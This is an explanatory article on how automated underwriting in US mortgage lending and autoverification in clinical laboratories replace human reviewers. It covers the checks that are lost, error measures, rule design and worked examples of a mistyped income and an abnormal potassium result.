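# Automated decisions in mortgage lending and medical testing, and the loss of human review

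## What human reviewers did and how they are being replaced

Mortgage lending and medical testing both used to depend on a person to open a file and decide whether it could go forward. Software now does much of that work. An automated underwriting system scores a mortgage application and recommends either approval or referral to a human reviewer. In hospital laboratories, computer rules can release a blood result to the doctor who ordered it without a staff member checking it, a practice called autoverification. In autonomous reading, software issues the finding for some medical images, such as photographs of the retina, without a specialist looking at them.

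Anyone who sets up an automated decision system, or judges whether it was set up well, needs to know what the human reviewers used to do. Underwriters and laboratory specialists made the decisions, but they also did other things while reviewing a file. Nobody had to list these tasks separately as long as the same people did them all.

### Four jobs in one sitting

A reviewer checked the inputs, judged the case, noticed what did not fit, and put a name to the decision.

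Human reviewers checked the inputs to a decision. An underwriter, the employee who decides for a lender whether a mortgage is an acceptable risk, had to establish that the payslip was genuine and that the income on it matched the income on the form. Some of this work is still required by the user guide that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the US agency that insures loans made by private lenders, wrote for its own scoring software. If a payslip arrives by fax, the lender has to examine the line at the top of the page to see where it came from, and the document must give the name and telephone number of someone who can confirm the figures. In a laboratory, the input is a tube of blood. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* describes a technician and then a clinical biochemist checking each result for problems such as burst red cells, clots,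 too little blood, the wrong tube or the wrong patient's name.

Zhao's *Underwriting*, a history of American practice, describes underwriters who assessed credit, capacity and collateral (roughly, whether the borrower had repaid before, whether they could repay now, and what the house was worth) but followed no fixed steps. They weighed a file's strengths against its weaknesses and considered how each part affected the others. This whole-file assessment is called manual underwriting. Golibersuch (1995), writing as lenders were starting to automate, stressed how much it relied on individual experience. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes biochemists working in much the same way, considering the patient's age, diagnosis and earlier results, when the sample was drawn, and any warnings from the instrument. Experienced reviewers do not always agree. For *The Performance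 of the Knowledge-Based System VALAB Revisited*, Valdiguie, Rogari and colleagues (1996) had seven supervisors at a Toulouse hospital separately review the same 338 chemistry reports, and they differed over 57.

Noticing what does not fit is a separate job from judging, because the reviewer is looking at something the form does not cover. A credit report might show that another lender checked the applicant's credit a month ago, which could mean a new debt that the application leaves out. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for pneumonia may see a broken rib. *Development and implementation of an automatic system for verification, validation and delivery* (Guidi, Poli and colleagues, 2009) gives the laboratory example of a normal urea result alongside a raised creatinine. The kidneys clear both substances, so the two usually rise together, and a reviewer who sees only one raised has reason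 to doubt the sample.

Finally, a human reviewer signed for the decision or result. *Contract Rights and Obligations* (2018), issued by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which includes the FHA, is part of the federal rules for FHA-insured loans. It requires an underwriter to certify that he or she has personally reviewed the appraisal and the credit application. In laboratories, the technician is responsible for the measurement, and a physician or other qualified specialist is responsible for whether the result makes biological sense. Guidi and colleagues note that the law in some countries requires that second approval. Radiologists also sign their reports.

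### The job that software takes over

People who build decision software test its judgement because that is the part they can score. Zhao reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two US government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and set the terms on which they buy, ran such tests in the 1990s. Their statistical models predicted default better than human underwriters did, provided the borrower's information had been entered accurately. Ensuring that accuracy was also part of the underwriter's job, but the companies ran the tests as if it had already been done.

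Zhao also describes what happened when this checking was not done. In the early 2000s, brokers and lenders inflated incomes, worked with dishonest appraisers or added dummy co-signers, and the software scored whatever they typed in. It is hard to say how much of this to blame on automation. Zhao places the fraud mainly in subprime lending, meaning loans at higher rates to riskier borrowers, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, note that specialist subprime lenders at first showed little interest in Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems. Underwriters could also falsify files. But these cases do show that an application could score well even if the payslip was fake.

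HUD's rules waive the requirement that an underwriter certify having personally reviewed the credit application when the FHA's statistical formula, the TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, rates the application as an acceptable risk. HUD was already describing a waiver of this kind as existing law in 2003. The loan forms have a space for the underwriter's identification number, and on these loans the FHA guide has the lender enter the scorecard's own identifier, ZFHA, so an auditor looking for blank fields would find none. A human underwriter still has to assess the appraisal, and the lender as a firm remains responsible for the loan, but no individual certifies having read the borrower's credit file.

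Software can catch some of the errors that human reviewers used to notice. *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014) describes rules that caught results in which albumin, one of the proteins in blood, exceeded total protein. This is impossible and usually means that the sample contained a bubble or was too small. A computer applies such a rule equally reliably at any hour, unlike a tired biochemist, but someone has to think of the rule beforehand. A human reviewer could also stop at an oddity that nobody had foreseen. When the reviewer is removed, nothing signals the loss of that check, because the released results look the same as before.

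### Four arrangements

How much of this work stops being done depends on the person's role in relation to the software. Four arrangements are common enough to describe separately.

In the mildest form of automation, software advises and a person decides. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a laboratory program that marks each report green or red according to its rules and shows the reason for any red. When the colour serves only as a warning, staff still decide whether to issue each report. The program can also issue every green report automatically. Moving from the first use to the second takes little technical work, but it removes the reviewer from most cases.

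With that change, laboratory software now finishes routine cases and refers the rest to human reviewers, as in FHA lending. Under HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, unless a listed circumstance forces a downgrade, and "Refer" means that an underwriter must review the file. The release threshold is the score or rule that separates the cases software finishes from those it refers. HUD forbids lenders to reject an applicant on the scorecard's result alone.

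Guidi and colleagues report that the urgent-testing laboratory of a Verona hospital received about 161 requests a day, of which 13 raised an alert. The physician on call approved 12 of those and held back one because of an error in the sample or the analysis. The figures do not show how many of the other 148 contained a fault that no rule caught.

Software can also replace one of two reviewers. European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. If software replaces one of them, a person still sees every image, but there is no second radiologist to notice a cancer that the first one misses.

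The last possibility is that no person reviews any case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software that examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Patients who test positive may well see an eye doctor afterwards, but nobody reads the photographs of those who test negative. A system that refers some cases to people can come close to this. In the laboratory that Krasowski and colleagues describe, 99.5% of results were released automatically by rules.

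### Counting the mistakes

Comparing a reviewer with a program requires counting two kinds of mistake separately. *Evaluation of the VALAB expert system* gives numbers for VALAB, a rule-based program that checks laboratory reports. The evaluation ran it on 591 blood-count reports that a panel of seven experts had also assessed. A "positive" here is a report that VALAB held back for a person to review.

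| | Held for a person | Released by VALAB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report needed a person | 58 (true positives) | 24 (false negatives) | 82 |
| Report was sound | 199 (false positives) | 310 (true negatives) | 509 |
| Total | 257 | 334 | 591 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that the check catches, here 58 of 82, or 70.7%. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it lets through, here 310 of 509, or 60.9%. A false negative is a faulty case that the check missed, and a false positive is a sound case that it stopped. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are faulty, here 82 of 591, or 13.9%. The experts' consensus defined what counted as faulty, so the table does not show any fault that all seven would have overlooked.

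In breast screening, a false positive is a healthy woman called back for more tests, and a false negative is a missed cancer. In lending, if "positive" means an application the lender rejects as too risky, a false positive is a good borrower refused, and a false negative is a bad loan approved.

A program can catch more of the reports that should be stopped if it also holds back many sound ones. When Valdiguie and colleagues compared VALAB with 19 human reviewers in five laboratories, the program caught 98% of the reports that should have been stopped, while the reviewers caught 83% on average. But VALAB let through only 31% of the sound reports, compared with 93% for the reviewers. In their own hospital's chemistry laboratory, the same researchers reached a sensitivity of 100% after adjusting the rules to agree with the experts on the very reports they were testing. Because the rules were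 fitted to those reports, the result is little evidence of how the program would perform on new reports.

The proportion of faulty reports among those released, and among those sent to reviewers, depends on how common faults are overall. Suppose VALAB kept the sensitivity and specificity in the table but only 1% of reports were faulty. Out of 10,000 reports, it would release about 6,060, of which about 29 would be faulty. That is about one in 200, compared with one in 14 in the actual evaluation, though the software would be no better at detecting faults. Reviewers would check the remaining 3,940 or so and find a fault in fewer than one in fifty.

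### When a mistake comes to light

All of these measures require someone to find out the right answer eventually, and the two fields differ greatly in whether anyone does.

A bad loan usually becomes apparent within a few years, when the borrower stops paying. But a default is imperfect evidence of a mistake, since a lender who makes a hundred loans, each with a 5% chance of default, should expect about five defaults without having misjudged anyone. Lenders rarely discover that they refused a good borrower, because without a loan there is no payment record to reveal the mistake (statisticians call this gap selective labels).

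A cancer missed at screening tends to be found late, either when symptoms lead to a diagnosis before the next scheduled screen (an interval cancer) or at the next screen itself. In both cases, someone has to go back to the old image to judge whether the tumour was visible at the time.

A wrong blood result may never be discovered. If a potassium reading is somewhat too high, the doctor may treat it, the next sample will read lower, and everyone will conclude that the treatment worked. As evidence for VALAB, Valdiguie and colleagues write that since 1988 no clinician at their hospital had questioned a report that the program had approved. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a clinician on the ward sees a plausible number but not the tube of blood it came from.

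### From 1988 to the present

Laboratories began automating review before the big mortgage systems did. VALAB went into service in Toulouse in November 1988, and *VALAB*, an early account of the program, reports that it had more than 4,000 rules. By 1996 it had more than 20,000 and was running in 35 European laboratories. Its designers insisted that it was meant to help the decision maker, not replace them, but in their chemistry laboratory the reports it approved went straight out over the hospital network. Krasowski and colleagues describe a laboratory at the University of Iowa that increased the share of results released by rule from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. The share is lower for other tests. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, which uses results from 2016 to 2020, reports that 77.8% passed and the rest went to manual review.

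In the early 1990s, people still underwrote most American mortgages by hand. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced its own automated system in 1993, with rules that its developers derived from watching expert underwriters. The industry-wide change dates from 1995, when Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter (in June, according to McDonald et al., 1997, *Desktop Underwriter*). At first, Desktop Underwriter applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules faster, while Loan Prospector applied new statistical ones. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite a 1996 report that Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers whose debt payments took 72% of their income, when the manual guidelines typically stopped at 36%.

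That difference let Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separate the effect of automating a judgement from the effect of changing it. They compared places where early Loan Prospector lenders had a large share of the market with places where early Desktop Underwriter lenders did. Automation alone had no statistically significant effect on house prices, but by their estimate the new rules explain at least half of the rise in US house prices between 1993 and 2002. The national estimate is rougher than the local comparison because it extrapolates from the early adopters. Still, it suggests how widely a single rule change can affect the market when many lenders depend on the same few programs, whereas individual underwriters would at least have made different mistakes.

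Lenders adopted the systems slowly at first. In the first half of 1997, they put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either program. Use then rose sharply during a refinancing boom of the kind that had previously forced lenders to hire many underwriters. In 2023, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, lenders used Fannie Mae's system, Freddie Mac's system or the FHA scorecard for over 80% of loans to owner-occupiers buying single-family homes. That figure probably includes loans that the software referred and a person then underwrote, so the share that no underwriter read must be somewhat lower.

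## How a mortgage application is decided without an underwriter

Suppose a borrower who earns $6,500 a month before tax applies for a mortgage. With the new loan, housing costs and other debt payments would total $2,600 a month, or 40% of income. Lenders call this percentage the debt-to-income ratio. If the lender hopes to sell the loan to Fannie Mae, the application will probably go through Desktop Underwriter (DU). According to Fannie Mae's *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report*, DU evaluates a substantial majority of the single-family loans the company acquires.

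### From the form to a recommendation

The lender's staff, or the borrower on the lender's website, types in the borrower's income, employer, savings and debts, the price of the house and the terms of the loan. DU combines these with data from a credit report, which records how the borrower has handled earlier debts but not what the borrower earns. Unless the lender has also ordered a separate income check, the only income figure DU has is the $6,500 typed into the application.

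DU then assesses how likely the borrower is to fall seriously behind on the loan. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the factors it uses. Those from the credit report are late payments, the age of the borrower's accounts, balances on cards and instalment loans, bankruptcies, foreclosures and recent applications for credit. Those from the application are the down payment, the savings that will remain after closing, the debt-to-income ratio, the type of loan and property, and whether the borrower will live there. A payment missed two months ago counts for more than one missed several years ago, and unpaid medical bills sent to collectors do not count.

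Fannie Mae does not publish the weights, but it says that a large down payment or ample savings can make up for other risks, and that a high debt-to-income ratio does the most harm when other serious risks are present. A 40% ratio therefore has no fixed effect on this application. *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending* (Schwartz and Threadgill, 2024) describes two patterns that Fannie Mae found in its loan records and built into version 12.0 of DU. At the same debt-to-income ratio, borrowers whose debts included student loans tended to repay better than borrowers who had only car loans, credit cards and mortgages. First-time buyers did as well as or better than comparable borrowers who had owned a home before. An underwriter reviewing one file at a time would have trouble noticing either pattern.

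DU also checks the loan against Fannie Mae's conditions for buying it, and some of these have little to do with the borrower. DU now marks a loan ineligible if Fannie Mae no longer accepts the appraiser's work, or if the appraisal rates the house's condition C6, the worst on the scale (Fannie Mae, *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 September Update*, 2026).

The lender gets back one of four recommendations.

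| Recommendation | What it means | What the lender can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | The risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's conditions | Collect the listed documents and close the loan |
| Approve/Ineligible | The loan fails at least one of the conditions | Change the loan, or keep it or sell it elsewhere |
| Refer with Caution | The risk is higher than Fannie Mae accepts through DU | Correct any wrong data and resubmit, or have a person underwrite the loan |
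| Out of Scope | DU cannot assess this kind of loan | Have a person underwrite it, if the loan type allows |

DU's four recommendations give Fannie Mae's view of whether it would buy the loan, but the lender decides whether to lend. That view depends on the accuracy of the data. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) rules out selling the loan as a DU loan only if the income, debts and credit record that DU considered were accurate.

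An approval also depends on the data entered. DU approves the application as typed, and someone then has to check that the figures are true. The findings report that comes with the approval lists what the lender must verify, how much cash the borrower needs at closing and how much must be left in savings afterwards.

### Freddie Mac, the FHA and stricter lenders

Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system, Loan Product Advisor, was formerly called Loan Prospector. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes how it worked in the 1990s. For most applications it returned either "accept" or "caution", and a loan marked "caution" could still qualify if a person underwrote it. Some lenders ran every application through Freddie Mac's or Fannie Mae's system and had staff underwrite only the ones it did not accept. They did this even with loans they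 meant to keep rather than sell, because an "accept" suggested that the loan was sound by the standards most of the industry followed.

Lenders reach the FHA's TOTAL scorecard through other underwriting software, including DU. *The FHA TOTAL Mortgage Algorithm*, a 2023 HUD article by Hoffberg and Reeder, explains that the scorecard predicts whether a loan will default early and lead to a claim on the FHA's insurance fund. Unlike DU, which Fannie Mae has tightened and loosened as the housing market changed, TOTAL does not factor the state of the economy into the score. HUD wants the same applicant to get the same answer in a recession as in a boom, because private lenders tend to pull back in recessions and borrowers then need FHA insurance more.

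Hoffberg and Reeder also give figures on how well TOTAL ranks risk, whereas Fannie Mae gives only relative figures for DU. Of nearly 5.8 million loans approved through TOTAL since 2004 and old enough to judge, about 450,000, or 7.8%, ended badly. If the scores carried no information, the lowest-scoring tenth of loans would contain a tenth of the bad ones. It contained 16% under the first version of the scorecard, 30% under the second and 25% under the third. The score therefore ranks risk, but even under the second version, 70% of the bad loans came from the other nine tenths. These figures somewhat understate how well TOTAL ranks risk, because they cover only approved loans and most of the lowest-scoring applications had already dropped out. Hoffberg and Reeder acknowledge that they cannot tell from FHA records how the applicants who were not approved would have done.

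Lenders can also add requirements stricter than those of any of these systems, known in the trade as overlays. One reason is that they may have to buy back a loan that turns out not to be as they described it. Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* notes that private mortgage insurers, who cover part of the loss when a borrower with a small down payment defaults, may also keep minimum credit scores that Fannie Mae has dropped. Since June 2026, a lender using one of DU's generic plans for adjustable-rate loans has been able to enter a higher interest rate than Fannie Mae's rules specify, and DU tests whether the borrower could afford the payments at that rate. An applicant with an Approve/Eligible recommendation may therefore still be turned down under a stricter rule, which software can also apply.

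### How much of the market this covers

According to the revised version of Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's paper, lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system for around two thirds of all US mortgage originations in 2023, including many loans that they did not sell directly to either company. The figure of over 80% mentioned earlier, also for 2023, comes from the first version, which counts the FHA scorecard as well but covers only home purchases by owner-occupiers, not refinancing or homes bought to rent. The difference between the two figures is therefore not the FHA's share of the market.

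Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that in the 1990s, lending and house price movements became more similar across counties whose lenders had adopted the same system, because those lenders also received each rule change at the same time. Fannie Mae used to revise DU's risk assessment once or twice a year. Schwartz and Threadgill write that technical changes in version 12.0 would allow up to four revisions a year from 2025.

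### What changed in 2025 and 2026

For years, Fannie Mae required a credit score of at least 620 before DU would approve a loan. (A credit score is a three-digit summary of a credit report, sold by companies such as FICO.) When two or more people applied together, the rule averaged their scores. For applications created from November 16, 2025, Fannie Mae replaced the 620 requirement with a minimum standard based on DU's own assessment of the credit report (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update*, 2025).

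Dropping the 620 minimum credit score was a small change. According to Fannie Mae's *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026), DU stopped using credit scores to measure risk in 2000, when the company replaced them with a model built from its own loans. The 620 minimum had remained as a separate requirement. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* predicted a "negligible impact" on the number of approvals, though this was the company's forecast about its own change. Freddie Mac had already dropped its minimum.

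Lenders must still order credit scores, because Fannie Mae uses them to set prices and inform investors. ABA Banking Journal's *HUD, FHFA roll out plans for new credit scoring in mortgages* (2026) reports that in April 2026 HUD adopted two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, for FHA loans, and Fannie Mae began accepting VantageScore 4.0 from a limited group of lenders. DU's recommendation on an application does not depend on which of these scores the lender uses.

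Until November, a borrower with a score of 610 knew that DU would not approve the loan, and an auditor could check that it had not. Now nobody outside Fannie Mae can see the minimum, so they can do neither. Seven months later, Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update* (2026) announced a revised risk assessment, including new minimum credit risk standards, which the company expected to cause a "moderate reduction" in Approve/Eligible recommendations. Fannie Mae added this item to the notice on June 17, ten days before the change applied to new applications, and gave neither the old minimum nor the new one.

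A U.S. News article carried by WTOP, a Washington radio station, reports that Fannie Mae also added machine-learning models to DU in January 2026. Fannie Mae's notices do not confirm this. The DU release that month, described in Fannie Mae's *DU for Government Loans Integration Impact Memo* (2026), was for changes to loans backed by the FHA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The next version of DU for ordinary loans followed in March. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1* (2026) lists changes for renovation loans, manufactured homes and rental income, among other things, but none involving machine learning.

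The article could still be right, because release notices mostly cover policy and rarely include the type of model DU uses. But the article also describes the older systems as algorithms that checked whether an application met certain criteria, although DU had been using a statistical model of past loans for 25 years by then. HUD is more open about its methods. Hoffberg and Reeder write that HUD staff use machine learning to forecast how mortgages will perform and evaluated more than 100 models in one annual review of TOTAL.

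Lenders and their suppliers also claim that decisions are much faster than before. Better, an online lender, told U.S. News that its system takes a median of two minutes and 24 seconds to reach a decision, and as little as 45 seconds. A technology consultant quoted in the same article said approval at Rocket Mortgage and Better takes eight minutes. Tavant, a software company, claims that refinance application time fell by 33% with its product, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). All of these figures come from companies or consultants, and a "decision" can come well before anyone has checked the documents.

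In the only independent measurement here, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that lenders who adopted automated underwriting in the 1990s shortened the time from application to closing by about two days. The software may have reached its recommendation in minutes even then, but the borrower still had to wait for the rest of the process. More of that process has since become automatic.

Some lenders want to automate less than Better does. A mortgage executive at Univest, a regional bank, told U.S. News that his staff use AI to help interpret complex tax returns but that a human makes the decision. Fannie Mae issued rules in April 2026 on how lenders should govern AI tools.

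### Checking income and property without an underwriter

An underwriter would traditionally have confirmed the $6,500 by asking for payslips and perhaps telephoning the employer. The lender can now order a report from an approved data supplier, and DU compares it with the application. The report may contain payroll records, a tax transcript or transactions from the borrower's bank account. According to Fannie Mae's *The mortgage industry's leading underwriting system*, DU can use bank data alone to confirm savings, employment, wages, pensions, alimony, child support, Social Security and disability payments.

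DU estimates gross monthly income from bank data by identifying a series of deposits that it can attribute to the borrower's job and assessing how recent and regular they are and how long they have continued. If it finds suitable deposits but cannot match them to the borrower, it sends the bank's description of the payment to the lender, and a person has to work out whose money it is.

Fannie Mae changed several of these checks in 2026. When a borrower had two jobs, DU used to compare the combined income with the records, so an overstatement at one job could cancel an understatement at the other. Since June, it has applied a stricter check that tries to validate each employer separately. Other changes made validation easier. DU now accepts a shorter history of deposits. Since September, borrowers on a fixed salary have needed only three months in their current job if their current and earlier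 jobs total at least 12 months. Previously, they needed 12 months in the current job, as hourly workers still do.

When DU validates employment, it also gives the lender a closing deadline. If the lender meets it, Fannie Mae gives up part of its right to hold the lender responsible for an error about the borrower's employment. When the validation uses a report from an employment database, the deadline is now ten business days after the report. The deadline only shortens the period in which a borrower could lose the job without anyone finding out before the loan closes.

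A year of bank data can also help the borrower. DU can check the data for regular rent payments and for signs that the borrower manages money well, and it counts what it finds only in the borrower's favour. Schwartz and Threadgill report that about 7% of recent applications came with enough bank data for the second check. DU may consider 12 months of transactions, but when the lender also uses the report to document savings, Fannie Mae requires a review of only the most recent 30 or 60 days. The required review would therefore miss any older payment that the software misread.

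The valuation of the house is also partly automated. On some loans, Fannie Mae offers to accept the lender's stated value without an appraisal, an option it calls value acceptance. In one variant, someone visits the property to collect data but gives no opinion on its value. When there is an appraisal, another Fannie Mae program, Collateral Underwriter, checks it. Since September 2026, DU has displayed a warning when Collateral Underwriter finds a heightened risk that the appraiser overvalued the property, and the lender should then review the appraisal carefully.

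These checks depend on one another more than they appear to. DU can reject a house rated C6 because an appraiser looked at it and recorded the rating. If Fannie Mae accepts the stated value and nobody visits the house, no one records its condition and DU can't apply that rule. The value estimate may be good for most houses on the street but wrong for one with a failing roof.

### What a person still does on an approved file

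A person still has to compare the application with the evidence. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) requires the lender to review the verification documents and check the verified figures against what it submitted to DU. The final loan must also match the last submission, within limits. For example, a refinancing loan can grow by $500 or 1%, whichever is less, if this does not affect its insurance, pricing or eligibility. If the borrower's verified savings fall short of the required reserve, the lender can proceed if they cover at least 90% of it. If the differences are larger, the lender has to submit the application to DU again.

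Staff also have to investigate the warnings that DU issues. The employer named on the form may not match the one in the payroll records, or someone who claims to be buying a first home may appear on an old mortgage. A borrower may also say that the house will be a main residence when Fannie Mae has just bought another loan to the same person on the same terms.

Lenders have one duty that DU does not prompt them to perform. If the credit report shows a foreclosure that DU's findings do not mention, the data may have failed to transfer, and the lender must make sure that the risk analysis takes the foreclosure into account. DU cannot flag the omission because it has no record of the foreclosure. Someone has to read both documents and notice the difference, which is close to what underwriters did when they read the whole file.

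Nobody has to judge the borrower on an Approve/Eligible loan, because DU has already made the overall risk assessment that Fannie Mae requires from the lender in manual underwriting. The remaining duties fall on the lender as a company, so it could divide them among several employees, with one checking the income and another the appraisal. All the required checks would then be done without anyone having read the whole file.

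### A mistyped income

Suppose whoever enters the application swaps two digits and types an income of $5,600 instead of $6,500. The same $2,600 of payments then comes to 46% of income instead of 40%. Typing $6,500 for someone who earns $5,600 makes a ratio of 46% look like 40%. The checks handle these two mistakes differently.

| Check | Earns $6,500, typed as $5,600 | Earns $5,600, typed as $6,500 |
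|---|---|---|
| Credit report | No income on it to compare | No income on it to compare |
| DU's risk assessment | Accepts 46% as true | Accepts 40% as true |
| DU's red-flag messages | Cover only occupancy and the property | Cover only occupancy and the property |
| Income validation, if ordered | May pass, since the records support at least $5,600 | Should fail to support $6,500 |
| Employee comparing payslip and form | Would see the difference | Would see the difference |
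| Rule on resubmitting to DU | Generally does not require it | Requires it |

A simple range check would not catch a $6,500 income typed as $5,600, because both numbers are plausible. Income validation is the automated check most likely to catch a typing error. It checks that the borrower's records support the income on the form, so it works best when the typed income is too high. Records of a $6,500 income also support a claim of $5,600, and whether DU would flag the difference depends on how close a match it requires.

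An employee who checks the form against a payslip should catch either mistake, but what the lender must do next depends on whether the form overstated or understated the income. Fannie Mae gives four examples of a recalculated debt-to-income ratio, all of them increases. The loan must go back through DU if the ratio rises from 35% to 40% or from 44% to 46%, but not if it rises from 46% to 48%. A correction from 40% to 46% would therefore require resubmission. If the income is higher than the form says, Fannie Mae requires resubmission only for loans with an income limit, such as those reserved for lower earners.

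If DU approved our borrower at 46%, the mistake hardly matters, because the loan is safer than it looked. But if 46% was enough to produce Refer with Caution, a borrower who could afford the loan may be turned away because two digits were swapped. The lender could correct the figure and resubmit, but lenders often wait for an approval before collecting payslips. Unless the lender had already ordered an income report or someone asks why DU referred the case, the lender may never look at the payslip that shows the correct income. An FHA applicant is better protected, because an underwriter must review a referred file and check the income.

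## How a test result is released without a specialist

An analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample and sends the result straight to the laboratory's computer. Because nobody types it in, swapped digits are much less of a danger than in a mortgage application. But a result can be accurate for the blood in the tube and still wrong for the patient, because the sample may be clotted, diluted or from someone else. The computer has to detect such faults from the result, the analyser's messages and the patient's earlier results.

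At Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, whose central laboratory runs about 6 million tests a year, each chemistry result passes through two programs. *Autoverification Improved Process Efficiency, Reduced Staff Workload, and Enhanced Staff Satisfaction* (Nuanin, Tientadakul and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. Middleware, a program that connects the analysers to the laboratory's main information system, first checks the analyser and the sample. The information system then checks the result itself. Results that pass every rule go to the doctor, and a technologist reviews the rest.

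### The rules in order

The order of the rules affects how quickly the software can stop. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019), a guideline from the US-based Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, recommends starting with the rule most likely to fail. If the analyser sends a question mark instead of a number, the software need not check anything else.

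Analysers send codes, called flags, with their results. In the guideline's examples, one flag means the result is above the range the instrument can measure, and the software holds the sample for staff to dilute and measure again. Flags that only mark a result as higher or lower than normal need no action. Whoever writes the rules needs the manufacturer's full list of flags, because the code shown on the analyser's screen may differ from the one it transmits.

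Under the next rule, the software holds patients' results for a test if a quality control sample gives a result outside its limits. Staff run these samples regularly and already know their correct values. In *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (2025), written for Croatian laboratories, Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues recommend this rule wherever software releases results as soon as the analyser finishes. Control samples can show that the analyser is working, but they can't detect a problem with a particular patient's tube.

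The analyser calculates interference indices, which measure how far burst red cells (haemolysis), bile pigment (icterus) or fat (lipaemia) have discoloured or clouded the sample, since each can distort some tests. Laboratories handle affected samples differently. Siriraj's middleware passes the result on with a comment. Bellvitge University Hospital in Barcelona leaves the result out of the report and states that the sample was haemolysed, according to *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021).

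A limit check holds any result outside a set range. For some tests, Siriraj uses the range that contained the middle 95% of its patients' past results, because many hospital patients are ill and the normal range would hold a large share of their results. This means about 5% of results will fail even when nothing is wrong with them. Other tests have no limit check, and the hospital automatically releases every result for D-dimer, a clotting test.

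The delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one:

change (%) = (current result − previous result) ÷ previous result × 100

The laboratory then has to decide how large a change is suspicious. One method is to calculate the reference change value (RCV), the largest change to expect from ordinary variation:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the variation that the analyser adds, and CV_I is the normal variation within one person, both as percentages. Setting Z at 1.96 covers 95% of ordinary changes, and the √2 accounts for variation in both measurements. For potassium, Rimac and colleagues give a CV_I of 3.9%. If CV_A is 1.5%, the RCV is about 12%.

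Hospital patients' test results vary more than healthy people's, partly because of their treatment. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro therefore based their limits on nearly 22,000 pairs of potassium results at Bellvitge, and set them so that the most extreme 10% of changes would fail. Changes between −19% and +22% would pass. They chose 10% partly because of how many results the staff had time to review.

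A delta check needs an earlier result, and only 55% of the potassium results at Bellvitge had one. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* notes the same limitation for new patients, whose results can be checked only against the other rules.

Consistency checks compare the results of different tests on the same sample. Siriraj's software holds a report if direct bilirubin is higher than total bilirubin, since the total includes it. The software also holds the sodium result if triglycerides, a type of fat, are above 800 mg/dL, so that staff can measure sodium by a method that fat does not affect.

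Laboratories disagree about whether software should release critical values, the results that suggest a patient's life may be in danger. Rimac and colleagues say that it never should, and that a person should check these results and report them to the doctor immediately. At the University of Iowa, a critical value in a blood count does not by itself stop automatic release, and staff also telephone the ward (Starks, Merrill and colleagues, 2021, *Use of middleware data to dissect and optimize hematology autoverification*). Holding a result gives someone a chance to spot a bad sample, but the doctor sees the number later.

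Any of these rules can contain mistakes. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a Chinese laboratory group that had written 25,487 rules by 2021 and was automatically issuing about 80,000 reports a day. When its staff checked 833 rules against real reports, they had to delete 51. Human error caused nearly two thirds of the failures. For example, someone had typed a letter in the wrong case, so the rule never produced a warning. In daily use, such a rule looks the same as a working rule that no result has triggered.

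Marquardt and colleagues also warn against relying on a vendor's ready-made rules. Differences in analysers, software and patients can make such rules ineffective and potentially dangerous.

### A potassium result that the software holds

Suppose a patient's potassium was 4.1 mmol/L on Monday and is 7.0 on Wednesday. The normal range is about 3.5 to 5.0, and a true level of 7.0 can stop the heart. The analyser shows no fault, and its latest control result was within limits. The haemolysis index, a measure of red cell damage in the sample, is also low. Burst red cells can raise the reading because cells contain potassium at 140 to 150 mmol/L.

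The result then fails the limit check, because Siriraj uses the critical value as its limit for potassium. It would also fail the delta check at Bellvitge, since the change is +71% and the upper limit is +22%. Either failure alone would send the result to a person.

The reviewer now has to decide whether the patient's potassium is really high or the sample is contaminated. Potassium EDTA, which stops blood clotting in the tubes used for blood counts, raises the potassium reading if some of it gets into the chemistry sample. *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia* explains that EDTA also binds calcium and magnesium, so a heavily contaminated sample shows low levels of both. A reviewer who sees a potassium of 7.0 with very little calcium would ask for a new sample. If the calcium is normal, the sample may still be mildly contaminated, but the high potassium may also be real, so the ward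 needs to know about it while someone takes more blood.

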